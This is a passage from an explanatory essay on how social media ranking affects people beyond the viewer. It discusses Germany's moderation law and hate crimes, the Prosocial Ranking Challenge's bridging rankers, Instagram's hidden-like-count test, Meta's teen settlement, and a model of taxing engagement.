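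Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) found in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* that, under the law, tweets about refugees became 19 percent less toxic among Twitter users whose earlier posts had been the most toxic. Part of this drop comes from the removal of hateful tweets, since the data include only tweets that were not removed.

To measure the effect offline, they compared towns by how many residents followed the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany, a far-right party with the largest Facebook following of any German party. If online hate contributes to attacks, the law should have reduced attacks most where many people had been seeing online hate. Anti-refugee incidents fell by 1 percent more for each standard deviation increase in followers per resident. Before the law, trends in incidents had been similar in towns with many followers and towns with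 few.

A comparison between towns cannot give the national total, because it leaves out any effect that all towns shared. Jiménez Durán and colleagues therefore also compared Germany with a weighted mix of other countries that had matched its hate crime rate before the law. After the law, Germany had 0.03 fewer hate crimes per 10,000 people each year than this mix, or about 250 fewer in a country of 83 million.

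The figure of 250 is less certain than the comparison between towns, because attacks on refugees had already peaked in early 2016 and other changes in Germany around the time of the law could account for some of the difference. The researchers checked for this in the town comparison and found that the end of the refugee crisis was unlikely to explain the result.

The law seems to have worked mainly by making attacks harder to organize. Its effect was twice as large for incidents with several attackers as for those with one, while surveys showed no improvement in social media users' attitudes toward refugees. A test that measured only viewers' opinions would have missed the benefit. A ranker like X's barely penalizes a hateful post in the feeds of the very people who might organize an assault.

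The law may also have helped bystanders. The platforms it covered gained about 8 percent more individual users, compared with other platforms and other countries. This can be consistent with the fall in engagement in the 2022 experiment. Jiménez Durán and colleagues point out that toxic posts can keep people on a site longer while making others less willing to join.

### Adding up viewers and targets

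The results for viewers and targets can all be right. In an invented example, a platform demotes the post mocking the baker, so that 100 people no longer see it. Positive numbers are gains from the demotion:

| Who is affected | People | Change for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 100 | −0.5 | −50 |
| Author of the post | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| Readers spared the viewers' rude replies | 200 | +0.1 | +20 |
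| The baker | 1 | +60 | +60 |
| **Everyone** | | | **+25** |

An experiment that surveyed only the viewers would show a loss of 50 and might lead the platform to stop demoting the posts, even though the demotion does more good than harm. If the baker gained 20 instead of 60, people other than the viewers would still gain 35 overall, but the viewers' loss of 50 would bring the total to −15. The demotion is worthwhile only if the baker gains more than 35.

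A larger experiment of the same kind would not measure the effect on the baker, because the extension changes only what its users see. Everyone else's feed is unchanged, so the baker still gets nearly all the same jeers and the author still has nearly the same audience. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues say that nobody should subtract their $158 from the benefits to targets as if both belonged to the same accounting.

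The $158 and Germany's 250 hate crimes also aren't directly comparable, because the extension hid about 8 percent of what people saw, including much ordinary rudeness, while the law targeted hate speech and other illegal posts. Neither experiment tested a filter that removed only threats and hate speech, which might be a much smaller loss to viewers and still provide most of the protection.

Even the viewers' row could change if a platform demoted toxic posts for everyone. Part of the loneliness may come from missing a quarrel that their friends are all discussing, and this would fade if the friends did not see it either. But friends whose posts reach nobody may stop posting, which would leave everyone lonelier. An experiment that changes one person's feed at a time cannot show which effect is stronger.

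The direction of the effect is therefore uncertain even for a post that nearly everyone would call harmful, particularly for later audiences. They are viewers too, and the mental-health experiment suggests that some of them would miss a toxic reshare if it were hidden, so a platform could be wrong to count the reshare as a loss to them.

A better test would demote toxic posts for whole clusters of friends, which is how Facebook and LinkedIn have tested other ranking changes. It would survey the posts' authors and the people they attack as well as the viewers. To detect offline attacks, a platform would have to vary its ranking by region and compare police records. Hate crimes are rare, so even a nationwide test might take years to produce a clear result.

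## The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

If hiding a friend's rude post can leave the viewer lonelier, a platform might do better to rank other posts higher instead. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest public test of rankers built for social outcomes, mostly took this approach. It changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the US presidential election.

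Their main aim was to reduce affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party's supporters and toward the other party's. Part of the benefit would go to other people. If Maya becomes less hostile toward people who vote differently, they may gain more than she does. The experiment measured feelings like Maya's, but not how anyone treated the other side.

### Changing feeds with a browser extension

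The team ran a competition for new ranking algorithms, and a panel of academics judged the entries. Three of the five rankers in the experiment came from the competition. The organizers chose the other two, which used classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund the work.

Participants installed an extension for the Chrome browser. Each time they opened a feed, it worked in three steps:

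1. The extension fetched a first batch of posts from the platform, usually about 50.
2. It sent their text to the team's server, where the participant's assigned ranker could reorder, remove or add posts.
3. The server returned the new list after half a second, and the browser displayed it.

The control group's feeds went through the same server with the same delay but came back unchanged, so slower loading cannot explain any difference between the groups. Ads stayed in place, as did photos and videos without text.

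| Ranker | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Sorted posts and comments by traits such as compassion and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but subtracted points for traits such as insults and moral outrage |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that contradicted party stereotypes |
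| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, up to 15 percent of the feed |

One example of a post that challenges a stereotype is news that Texas produces more solar energy than California.

None of these rankers added a spillover term to the platform's own score. For the two that only reordered posts, the platform still chose which 50 posts a person might see, mostly by predicted engagement, and the new ranker then ordered them without using the platform's score. A post typically moved about 15 places out of 50, or 30 percent of the list's length.

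### Bridging by traits and by approval

Bridging-based ranking favors posts that people on opposing sides both value, or posts with traits that seem likely to ease division. The Challenge tried both versions.

The trait version uses classifiers that score a text from 0 to 1 on each trait. In Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, a post's score is

$$S = B - \tfrac{1}{2}P - \tfrac{1}{2}T$$

where $B$ is the average of six good traits: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. $P$ covers divisive persuasion, such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and $T$ covers toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. Uprank Bridging uses only $B$.

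Diverse Approval instead used a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find a post. The lower of the two ratings became the post's bridging score, and a post needed at least 3 to qualify.

The two versions can disagree. Suppose Maya's town is debating a ban on wood stoves. One post is a respectful personal story by someone with asthma who supports the ban. Another is a furious complaint that the council spent a fortune on a new sign. With invented scores:

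| Post | $B$ | $P$ | $T$ | Score by traits | Democrats, Republicans | Score by approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma story | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 5, 2 | 2 |
| Complaint about the sign | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 4, 4 | 4 |

The trait version puts the asthma story first because it is kind, even though one side dislikes it. The approval version would reject the story and accept the complaint, which unites the town in anger at the council.

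Both versions depend on how a model rates a text. Jigsaw's classifiers had performed well when tested against human labels, but the team dropped the "nuance" classifier because it mostly measured comment length. The team did not systematically check the language model's predictions of what Democrats and Republicans would like.

A platform could use real votes instead. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an online experiment in which 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts. Another 1,000 people then saw three posts each. Posts that both sides had approved of brought liberals and conservatives closer together on some topics. Posts that a person's own side had approved of led to the most polarized and least accurate beliefs, yet people rated these feeds as more insightful.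 With real votes, a platform doesn't have to guess what each side likes, but new posts have no votes yet.

### Less polarization and worse experiences

Stray and colleagues averaged the effects of all five rankers, as they had planned in advance:

| Outcome | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Index of affective polarization | −0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05) |
| Gap between feelings toward the two parties | −1.5 degrees out of 100 (p < 0.1) |
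| Index of good experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations (p < 0.01) |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day (p < 0.01) |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day (p < 0.01) |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day (p < 0.01) |

The gap is measured in degrees on a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's voters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap averaged about 40 degrees, so a fall of 1.5 degrees closes less than 4 percent of it. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, which makes 1.5 degrees equal to two and a half years of growth. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3 degrees to no change.

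About half of the reduction in polarization came from people feeling cooler toward their own party and the rest from feeling warmer toward the other party, although neither change is statistically significant by itself. A platform that wants to count effects on other users should probably not give the two changes equal credit. Maya's Republican neighbor may benefit if she likes Republicans more, but it is not clear who benefits if she likes Democrats less.

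The changes in time spent look small because people used these sites in the browser for only a few minutes a day. In relative terms, time spent fell by about 7 percent on Facebook and about 11 percent on Reddit, and rose by about 11 percent on X. Stray and colleagues take the rise on X as evidence that a platform's current ranking is not always the best for business, so a change can be good for both society and the company.

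The extension changed all three sites at once, so some of the extra time on X may have come from Facebook and Reddit. A platform that adopted the same ranker on its own might see a different result.

The averages for time also almost exactly match those for the two rankers that only reordered posts, probably because these two started in early September, about a month before the others. The statistical model compared people with the same enrollment date and the same number of days since their start, so most users of the later rankers had no match in the control group. The separate results for the later rankers vary more. On X, Challenging Stereotypes raised use by 0.36 minutes a day and Add News by 0.19, but Diverse Approval lowered it by 0.51.

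The experience index covered whether people had recently had a meaningful connection on each site, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). These rankers added posts from accounts people did not follow, and bad news or a challenge to one's beliefs can be unpleasant.

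Add News also had the largest estimated effect on polarization, at −0.044 standard deviations. The "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" ranker did almost as well, at −0.042, without clearly worsening people's experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five. The other three rankers had smaller effects that were not statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to show that any one ranker was better than another.

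Well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence and beliefs about the other side's support for it did not measurably change. Neither did knowledge of the news, even for people who got Add News. Trust in people in general, which the team had listed as a secondary outcome, rose slightly.

### Ten outcomes, five rankers and many dropouts

As with LinkedIn's many metrics, some of the Challenge's p-values below 0.05 could be due to chance. With ten outcomes, the simplest correction is to require a p-value below 0.005. The decline in people's experiences, with a p-value of about 0.002, would meet that threshold, but the fall in polarization, at about 0.02, would not.

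This correction is probably too strict for polarization, since four of the five rankers were designed to reduce it and all five estimates are in the expected direction. But the agreement between estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because every ranker was compared with the same control group. If control users became slightly more polarized by chance, all five rankers would appear to reduce polarization.

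Averaging across the five rankers gives a larger sample and a single main result, so the team could not pick the best ranker afterward. But no platform would install an average of five rankers. The result is stronger evidence that researchers can design feeds that reduce polarization a little than it is for any particular design.

Many participants also dropped out of the study. In the registered plan, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the team hoped to start with about 15,000 people and end with at most 12,000. About 17,000 people installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025.

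The losses in the first week cannot have biased the comparison between groups, because everyone kept their normal ranking for at least 14 days. Later dropout could have biased it if, for example, Add News drove away the people it annoyed most and so looked better among those who stayed. Stray and colleagues found that treated and control users answered the later surveys at nearly the same rate, and that people with similar backgrounds were about equally likely to stay in either group. This makes such bias less likely, although people can differ in ways that a background survey does not record.

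Dropout limits who the results apply to. The team screened about 255,000 people to find participants who used social media on a computer at least 30 percent of the time and were willing to keep a stranger's extension in their browser. About 62 percent of participants leaned Democratic.

### Other experiments with political feeds

The Challenge built on an experiment that tested a more direct change. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 partisan X users during the 2024 campaign for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

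For a week, the extension moved these posts far down some participants' feeds. Their feelings toward the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, the extension added more such posts, and feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees. Seeing fewer of the posts also made people less angry and sad while they scrolled, but surveys after the experiment showed no lasting effect on emotions.

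Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with this 2.1, but Piccardi and colleagues' figure includes only the change in feelings toward the other party, while the Challenge's also includes cooler feelings toward people's own party. If that cooling accounts for half of the 1.5 degrees, the comparable effect is around 0.7 degrees, a third of Piccardi and colleagues' figure. However, the Challenge's effect had months to fade, whereas Piccardi and colleagues measured theirs the day after the experiment.

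The preprint of their experiment, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), found no significant changes in engagement. ScienceBlog reports that in the published version, however, people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, although they reacted to a slightly higher share of what they saw.

A platform might reduce hostility by giving viewers more of what they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked 806 Twitter users about the top ten tweets Twitter's ranker had picked for them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The ranker's picks expressed more anger and more hostility toward the other political side, and they made readers feel worse about that side. Users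 did not prefer the political tweets it chose. This may help explain how a different ranking could increase time on X, although the data are from February 2023 and X has changed its ranker since.

Milli and colleagues then ranked the same tweets by whether each viewer wanted to see more like them. This ranking showed less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the viewer's politics. Better estimates of what viewers want would remove some of the harm to other people without any spillover term. But they would not add posts that viewers would rather skip, even if those posts might make viewers fairer to their opponents.

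Turning off a ranker may not undo its effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned American users to X's ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important. People who moved the other way hardly changed. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

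This matters for the Challenge because its participants kept the follow lists they had built under the old rankers. A new ranker might do more for someone who uses it from the start. Gauthier and colleagues' result also shows a spillover onto authors, since activists gain followers who stay and other authors have to compete with them for attention.

Bluesky, a smaller network, lets anyone build a feed, so researchers can write the whole ranker themselves. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) gave about 2,000 American users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed the newest first, and the third reduced the influence of extreme users who post often.

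After the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57 percent more political posts than people with the chronological one, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). People with the engagement feed also overestimated how much people in their network disliked the other party. The third feed had fewer toxic posts than the engagement feed, and people enjoyed Bluesky more with it after the election.

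Kellogg Insight attributes the lower toxicity entirely to reducing the influence of extreme users. But Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a ranker that also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, so reducing that influence may not have been enough. The enjoyment result is encouraging, but it can't show that the feed would keep people on Bluesky, because participants were required to log in twice a day and to post or react at least three times a week.

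### Would the effects grow on a whole platform?

*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, by the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team, gives three reasons to expect larger effects if a platform adopted these rankers. A platform could also change feeds on phones. People who become less polarized may share less polarizing material with their friends. Authors, including journalists and politicians, may write differently once a different kind of post succeeds.

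The argument about phones is the strongest. Someone who does half of their scrolling on a phone got the new ranking only half of the time. If the effect is proportional to exposure, applying the ranking to all of their scrolling would double it to 3 degrees. The effect might less than double, since the tenth thoughtful post of the day may have less effect than the first.

The evidence for effects through friends is mixed. In the 2022 experiment that hid toxic posts from people, their own posts were less toxic, but on Bluesky the choice of feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. The Challenge team has not yet analyzed the 1.2 million posts and comments it recorded from participants. If treated users' posts were less hostile, their friends probably saw some benefit. If not, this source of growth would look much less likely.

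Authors would almost certainly respond to a ranking change across a whole platform, as publishers and parties did to Facebook's in 2018. They had no reason to respond to the Challenge, because its participants made up a tiny part of any large author's audience. If attacks stopped spreading, some politicians might attack their opponents less. Others might keep the attack and open it with a touching personal story, which the trait classifiers score highly. The experiment doesn't show which response would be more common.

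Some harms would grow too. If every feed gave 15 percent of its places to the 95 outlets in Add News and people read as many posts as before, all other authors together would lose about 15 percent of their views. In the experiment, this loss was too small for any author to notice. Challenging Stereotypes and Diverse Approval removed political posts altogether, some presumably from friends, so they could also risk the loneliness found in the mental-health study of toxic posts.

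So the total effect could be larger or smaller than the one Stray and colleagues measured. They are probably right that polarization would fall more if the new ranking also reached phones and hostile authors had less success, but the effect on people's experiences might get worse.

### What a platform-wide test would need

The platform would have to run the new ranker on every device and let it select from all available posts, instead of reordering a batch that an engagement ranker had already picked. To detect effects on friends, it would need a cluster or ego-cluster test with polarization surveys. It would also have to record whether authors who lost views kept posting.

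Effects this small require a very large sample. If the true effect on polarization is 0.027 standard deviations, an experiment as precise as the Challenge would produce a significant result only about 60 percent of the time. Raising this to 80 percent would take about one and a half times as many participants. If clusters made the margin of error 3.5 times as wide, as in Facebook's test of job advertisements, the platform would need roughly 180,000 people. The Challenge could not recruit nearly that many with more than $400,000, but a company with a billion users could.

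Authors' incentives are harder to test. A senator whose audience is spread across the country will not change style because 5 percent of that audience has a new ranker. The new ranker would have to cover most of an author's audience, perhaps by starting in some countries or language communities months before others. A platform could also randomize by city, because a city's newspapers and council members mostly write for local readers, and see whether they change how they write. This would reveal little about national politicians, who probably matter more for polarization.

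Some of the Challenge's researchers are now building GreenEarth, an open-source system that will offer prosocial feeds to Bluesky users. These feeds can work on phones and stay in place for years. But people who choose a calmer feed will probably differ from those who don't, so a fair test would still have to assign feeds at random. People who write posts will also have little reason to adapt until a large part of their audience uses a prosocial feed.

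## Instagram's test of hidden like counts

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed which posts people saw. A platform can also keep the order of the feed and change the information people see about each other's posts. In 2019 Instagram, which belongs to the same company as Facebook, began a test that hid the number of likes on other people's posts. Staff called it Project Daisy.

A public like count affects other people in two ways. It exposes the author to comparison. If Maya's neighbor gets 4 likes on a post about his repaired bicycle in a feed where other posts have 400, everyone who sees the post also sees how few people liked it. The count also gives viewers a rough guide to which posts are worth their time.

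A ranker could spare the neighbor some embarrassment by showing his post to fewer people, but he would then get even fewer likes. Hiding the like count removes the embarrassment without reducing his audience, but viewers can no longer use the count as a guide.

### From the first test to an optional setting

In April 2019, Instagram announced a test that would hide a post's like count from everyone but its author. Adam Mosseri, who had moved from News Feed to run Instagram, wanted to make the app "less of a competition", especially for young people, according to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*. The project was also meant to improve the company's reputation, according to internal documents that Frances Haugen disclosed. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, reproduces many of the results in those documents.

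The company had reason to think like counts bothered people. In its earlier research, 37 percent of teenagers said fear of getting too few likes or comments was a reason they had abandoned a post. In a later survey of 36,000 teenagers, 27 percent of girls said other people's like counts often or very often made them feel worse about themselves.

After the test, the research team tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram, but called the decision "a judgment call". It advised against launching on Facebook, where likes were "not a top concern for people". Instagram planned to launch Daisy on March 3, 2020, but did not. A later internal document discussed whether to launch Daisy with some changes or block it because it had missed commercial targets, including revenue.

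In May 2021 the company left like counts visible by default and gave everyone the option to hide them. Meta's *Giving People More Control on Instagram and Facebook* explains that hiding counts was "beneficial for some and annoying to others", since people use them to see what is popular.

### Lower revenue and less interest in likes

In its main test, Instagram gave the new design to 12 percent of its monthly users for six weeks at the end of 2019. The table shows results for users of all ages.

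| Outcome | Effect of hiding counts |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% ± 0.9 |
| Ad clicks | −0.92% ± 0.30 |
| Ads seen in the feed | −0.06% ± 0.19 |
| Likes | −1.16% ± 0.32 |
| Comments | −2.13% ± 0.70 |
| Time on the app | −0.29% ± 0.24 |
| People posting to the feed each day | −0.02% ± 0.42 |

People saw about as many ads as before but clicked on fewer. The revenue loss could have been anywhere from 0.1 to 1.9 percent. The last row is some evidence against the idea that fear of a low like count keeps people from posting, because hiding the counts should then have led more people to post.

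Instagram also surveyed users before, during and after the test. These are the average answers of about 5,500 younger users in the final survey, where a higher number means more, easier or better:

| Question | Counts visible | Counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| How much did you care about your number of likes? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
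| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Would hiding counts make Instagram better for you? | 3.12 | 3.30 |
| Would it make Instagram better for other people? | 3.11 | 3.31 |

Every row except the first shows a clear difference. Older users' answers changed in the same directions, but mostly by smaller amounts. Three weeks into the test, older users with hidden counts felt slightly worse when looking at their feeds, but this difference had almost disappeared by the end.

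### Two readings of the same survey

The company concluded that Daisy did little for well-being. Screenagers, a documentary project about young people and screens, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Daisy "didn't improve life for teens". Mosseri told reporters that hiding likes had changed how people felt much less than Instagram expected. The Harvard researchers say the test had positive effects on teenagers' well-being and criticize the company for discounting them.

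The company bases its reading on the first row of the survey, while the Harvard researchers use the other rows. Teenagers with hidden counts cared less about likes and compared themselves less with others. They also thought more highly of hidden counts, but people can approve of a design without feeling better because of it. The survey therefore doesn't justify the Harvard researchers' description of these results as an improvement in well-being.

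The company's finding is also weaker than it sounds. With about 2,750 people in each group, the margin of error on the first row is roughly 0.05 standard deviations. In the experiment mentioned earlier, leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by only about 0.06, so a survey of this size could easily miss the benefit of hiding like counts. The survey question was also about how people felt while looking at their feeds, whereas much of the worry was about posting. Another internal study found that Daisy reduced negative social comparison by 2 percent.

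Most likely, hidden counts made likes matter a little less to teenagers, and any effect on their mood was too small for the survey to detect.

The evidence from Facebook is harder to interpret. Facebook tested the design only in Australia. The Harvard researchers say that teenagers there saw similar benefits, but in the published table, younger Facebook users who had tried hidden counts rated them lower than those who had not (2.94 against 3.20). Either these users did not like the change or the scale for this question was reversed. The researchers suspect that Facebook dropped the project because teenagers were only about 5 percent of its users.

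### Popularity as a guide to quality

One participant in Instagram's research said he would normally scroll past a meme, but might read it if it had a hundred thousand likes. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two reasons for such behavior. People may not be able to judge a post until they have read it, so they treat its popularity as a noisy sign of quality. They may also value popularity itself, because they can discuss a popular post with more of their friends.

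In their model, each post on the screen has an appeal $d_i$, which is the sum of its quality, its popularity and an advantage for a high position. The probability that a viewer picks post $i$ is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{d_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{d_j}}$$

The 1 stands for the option of picking nothing. Suppose Maya sees two posts in equally good positions. The bicycle post has a quality of 1 and a popularity of 0, and a celebrity's post has a quality of 0.5 and a popularity of 1. Hiding the counts sets both popularity terms to zero.

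| | Counts visible | Counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Maya picks the bicycle | 33% | 51% |
| Maya picks the celebrity | 55% | 31% |
| Maya picks nothing | 12% | 19% |
| Average quality she gets | 0.60 | 0.66 |

With hidden counts, Maya picks a post less often but gets more out of the feed. A fall in likes and clicks like the one Instagram measured could therefore come with a gain for viewers. It could also come with a loss. If the two posts' qualities were swapped, making the celebrity's post the better one, Maya would get 0.82 with visible counts and still 0.66 with hidden ones.

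Visible counts can also distort the ranking. A ranker that treats every click as a sign of quality will promote posts that people clicked on because they were already popular. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the losses from this mistake can grow in proportion to time. Hiding counts should make clicks more informative, but a ranker that favors posts with many likes will still put them near the top, and viewers may take that position as a hint.

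All this assumes that viewers want quality. If Maya enjoys a post more because all her friends are talking about it, hiding its popularity takes away something she wants. Instagram's survey showed that people found popular posts harder to spot, but not whether they cared because they wanted good posts or because they enjoyed posts more when others liked them too.

### One setting for viewers and one for authors

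The options of May 2021 let people hide counts in two places, on everyone else's posts and on their own.

Someone who hides like counts on other people's posts can stop comparing those numbers with their own. Each author benefits very little, because all their other viewers still see the counts, and the person deciding whether to hide them doesn't take that benefit into account. Suppose Maya would lose 3 units because she could no longer use the counts to find good posts, and gain 2 from comparing herself less. She also sees posts by 40 authors, who would each gain 0.1 from having one fewer person judge their numbers. Hiding the counts would be worth −3 + 2 + 4 = 3 units overall, but Maya would be 1 unit worse off, so she leaves them visible. If everyone makes the same choice, all viewers still see every author's counts.

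Hiding the count on one's own post protects the author better, because it applies to every viewer, whatever Maya's own settings are. But viewers lose the count as a guide, and they may draw conclusions from its absence. Suppose three of Maya's friends get 10, 50 and 100 likes. The one with 100 has the least reason to hide the count. If the other two hide theirs, a viewer who understands this will guess that each got about 30. The friend with 50 then looks better by showing the count, so viewers may take a hidden count as a sign that the post did poorly.

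Real users will not reason this strictly, and some popular authors hide their counts on principle. But the authors who most need the setting may still avoid it if using it looks like an admission that their counts are low. When a platform hides everyone's counts by default, users can't infer anything about an author from a missing count.

Defaults also matter because few people change them. When the states' lawsuit against Meta came to trial in 2026, a former employee testified about another optional Instagram tool, which prompted teenagers to take a break after scrolling for a long time. Only 0.165 percent of them turned it on, according to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*. Mosseri objected in court to the emphasis on low usage, according to the Associated Press' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026). The figure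 shows how few people an optional tool can reach, though it does not measure how many hide like counts.

### What a test on 12 percent of users can miss

The number of people who see an author's like count depends on which of his viewers are in the test. If Instagram had chosen 12 percent of users individually, about 88 of every 100 people who saw an author's post would still have seen its like count, whether or not the author was in the test. Because of this network interference, comparing authors in the test with other authors would have shown no effect of having fewer people see their counts.

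Instagram called its main experiment a "network test", which normally means that connected users get the same version. As in the earlier example of clusters, this captures only part of the spillover.

If 40 percent of an author's viewers belong to the author's own cluster, and authors' relief is proportional to the number of viewers who cannot see the count, the test measures about 40 percent of the full benefit. It could measure much less. A teenager may feel no relief until the count is hidden from nearly all of her classmates, since any classmate who can see it can tell the rest. This may be why people did not post more.

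The survey may still have picked up some of the relief that hiding counts from everyone would bring, because people who saw no counts on their own screens may have assumed that nobody else did either. One participant welcomed the change because "I'll be the only one that will notice if it flopped", which was probably untrue for many viewers during the test. The survey could not have picked up changes in how classmates treat an unpopular post, because many of them could still see the number.

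### Grosser's criticism and a change on X

Ben Grosser, an artist, has made browser extensions since 2012 that hide all the numbers on social media sites. Grosser, in *Instagram’s Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*, writes that his users feel less anxious, less competitive and less compelled to post. He argues that Instagram's version was too feeble to show such effects:

- Hiding other people's counts took six taps, and hiding one's own took three more for every post.
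- Authors still saw their own totals, including in notifications.
- Counts stayed visible by default.
- Comment, view and follower counts remained, so people could compare those instead.

The complaints about taps and defaults apply to the 2021 settings but not to the 2019 test, which hid the counts without asking people to do anything. The other two complaints are fair criticisms of the test. Nieman Lab's *A thumb on the scale* points out that viewers could even recover the hidden number by opening the list of people who had liked a post and counting them. Grosser's own evidence has a different weakness, since people who install a tool to hide numbers are probably the ones most bothered by them.

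X made a related change on June 12, 2024, when it hid who had liked a post but not how many people had. This protects people who like a post rather than its author. *When "Likers" Go Private* (2026) compares likes on about 154,000 posts from before and after the change and finds no detectable increase in likes on posts from accounts that are risky to endorse in public. In a survey experiment with 203 users, people said they were modestly more willing to like such posts in private, but the average likelihood of liking posts did not change significantly.

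People may not act as they say they would, or a few very active or automated accounts may give most of the likes. Either way, the result is a reason not to expect too much from hiding information about likes, though it does not show whether authors feel better when their totals are private.

### Hidden counts by default for teenagers

The states' lawyers used Daisy as evidence against Meta. In their October 2023 complaint, partly reposted in *Facebook and Instagram's Utilization of Dopamine-Driven Features to Foster User Engagement* (metaeatsbrains, 2023), they alleged that Meta misrepresented why it had not hidden like counts by default for young users. At the 2026 trial, according to Platformer, the states presented evidence that Meta had expected to lose 1 percent of its advertising revenue and then declined to change the default. Meta has long called the study's results inconclusive.

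The motive is unclear from the documents. Staff considered blocking the launch over the revenue loss, so it was clearly a factor in the discussion. But the survey found only modest benefits, and some users disliked the change.

On August 26, 2026, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) lists hidden like and reaction counts among the new defaults for teenagers. *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that a judge approved the agreement the same day, which set a six-month deadline for the product changes.

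Meta says teenagers will not see the numbers on other people's posts or on their own. This goes further than Daisy, which let authors see their totals. It should reduce the pressure of watching their own numbers, but it may also remove some of the encouragement that keeps people posting.

The default should protect teenagers from one another much better than the optional setting did. If 80 percent of a teenager's viewers are teenagers, and 90 percent of those keep the default, 72 percent of her audience will not see her like count. Adults may still see it, because Meta describes only what teenagers will see.

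The settlement also provides for an independent research foundation, which will receive data from users who consent. If Meta introduced hidden like counts in some states a few weeks before others, the foundation could compare teenagers whose classmates had nearly all stopped seeing the counts with teenagers whose classmates still saw them.

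## Taxing platforms for the effects of engagement

In a legal settlement, Meta agreed to hide teenagers' like counts by default. Instead of requiring a specific design change, a government can let the platform choose its design and tax the resulting engagement, revenue or harm. Such a tax is meant to give the platform a financial reason to consider effects on others, whereas a spillover term includes those effects directly in the ranker.

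### A model of an engagement tax

In *Ranking for engagement* (*Journal of Public Economics*, 2026), Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio model a platform that has to pay for every like and share. The players are the platform and a large number of readers, who choose among many news items.

Each reader has a rough idea of some fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Some readers guess too high and others too low, but both their guesses and the news items center on the truth. Readers can tell from a headline which side an item is on, and most prefer items on their own side, but they have to click to find out how extreme an item is. Each reader clicks on one item, more often one near the top, and may then "highlight" it by liking or sharing it. Readers highlight only items close to their own view, and readers with extreme views are more likely to highlight anything.

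The platform chooses one number, the weight $\eta$ on highlights. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a click followed by a highlight adds $1+\eta$. The next reader sees the items in order of popularity. In the long run, an item's clicks are roughly proportional to $1+\eta\mu$, where $\mu$ is the chance that someone who clicks on it also highlights it.

Because extreme readers highlight more, a larger $\eta$ moves extreme items up the list. More of the extreme readers then find something they want to like or share, so engagement rises. In simulations, raising $\eta$ from 0 to 100 moved what people read further from the truth, from an average distance of 2.4 to 3.6. It also increased polarization, which measures how far apart the two sides' reading is, from 1.8 to 2.8.

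The platform wants as many clicks and highlights as possible. With a tax of $\tau$ on each highlight, it maximizes

$$\Pi(\eta) = \text{clicks}(\eta) + \text{highlights}(\eta) - \tau \cdot \text{highlights}(\eta)$$

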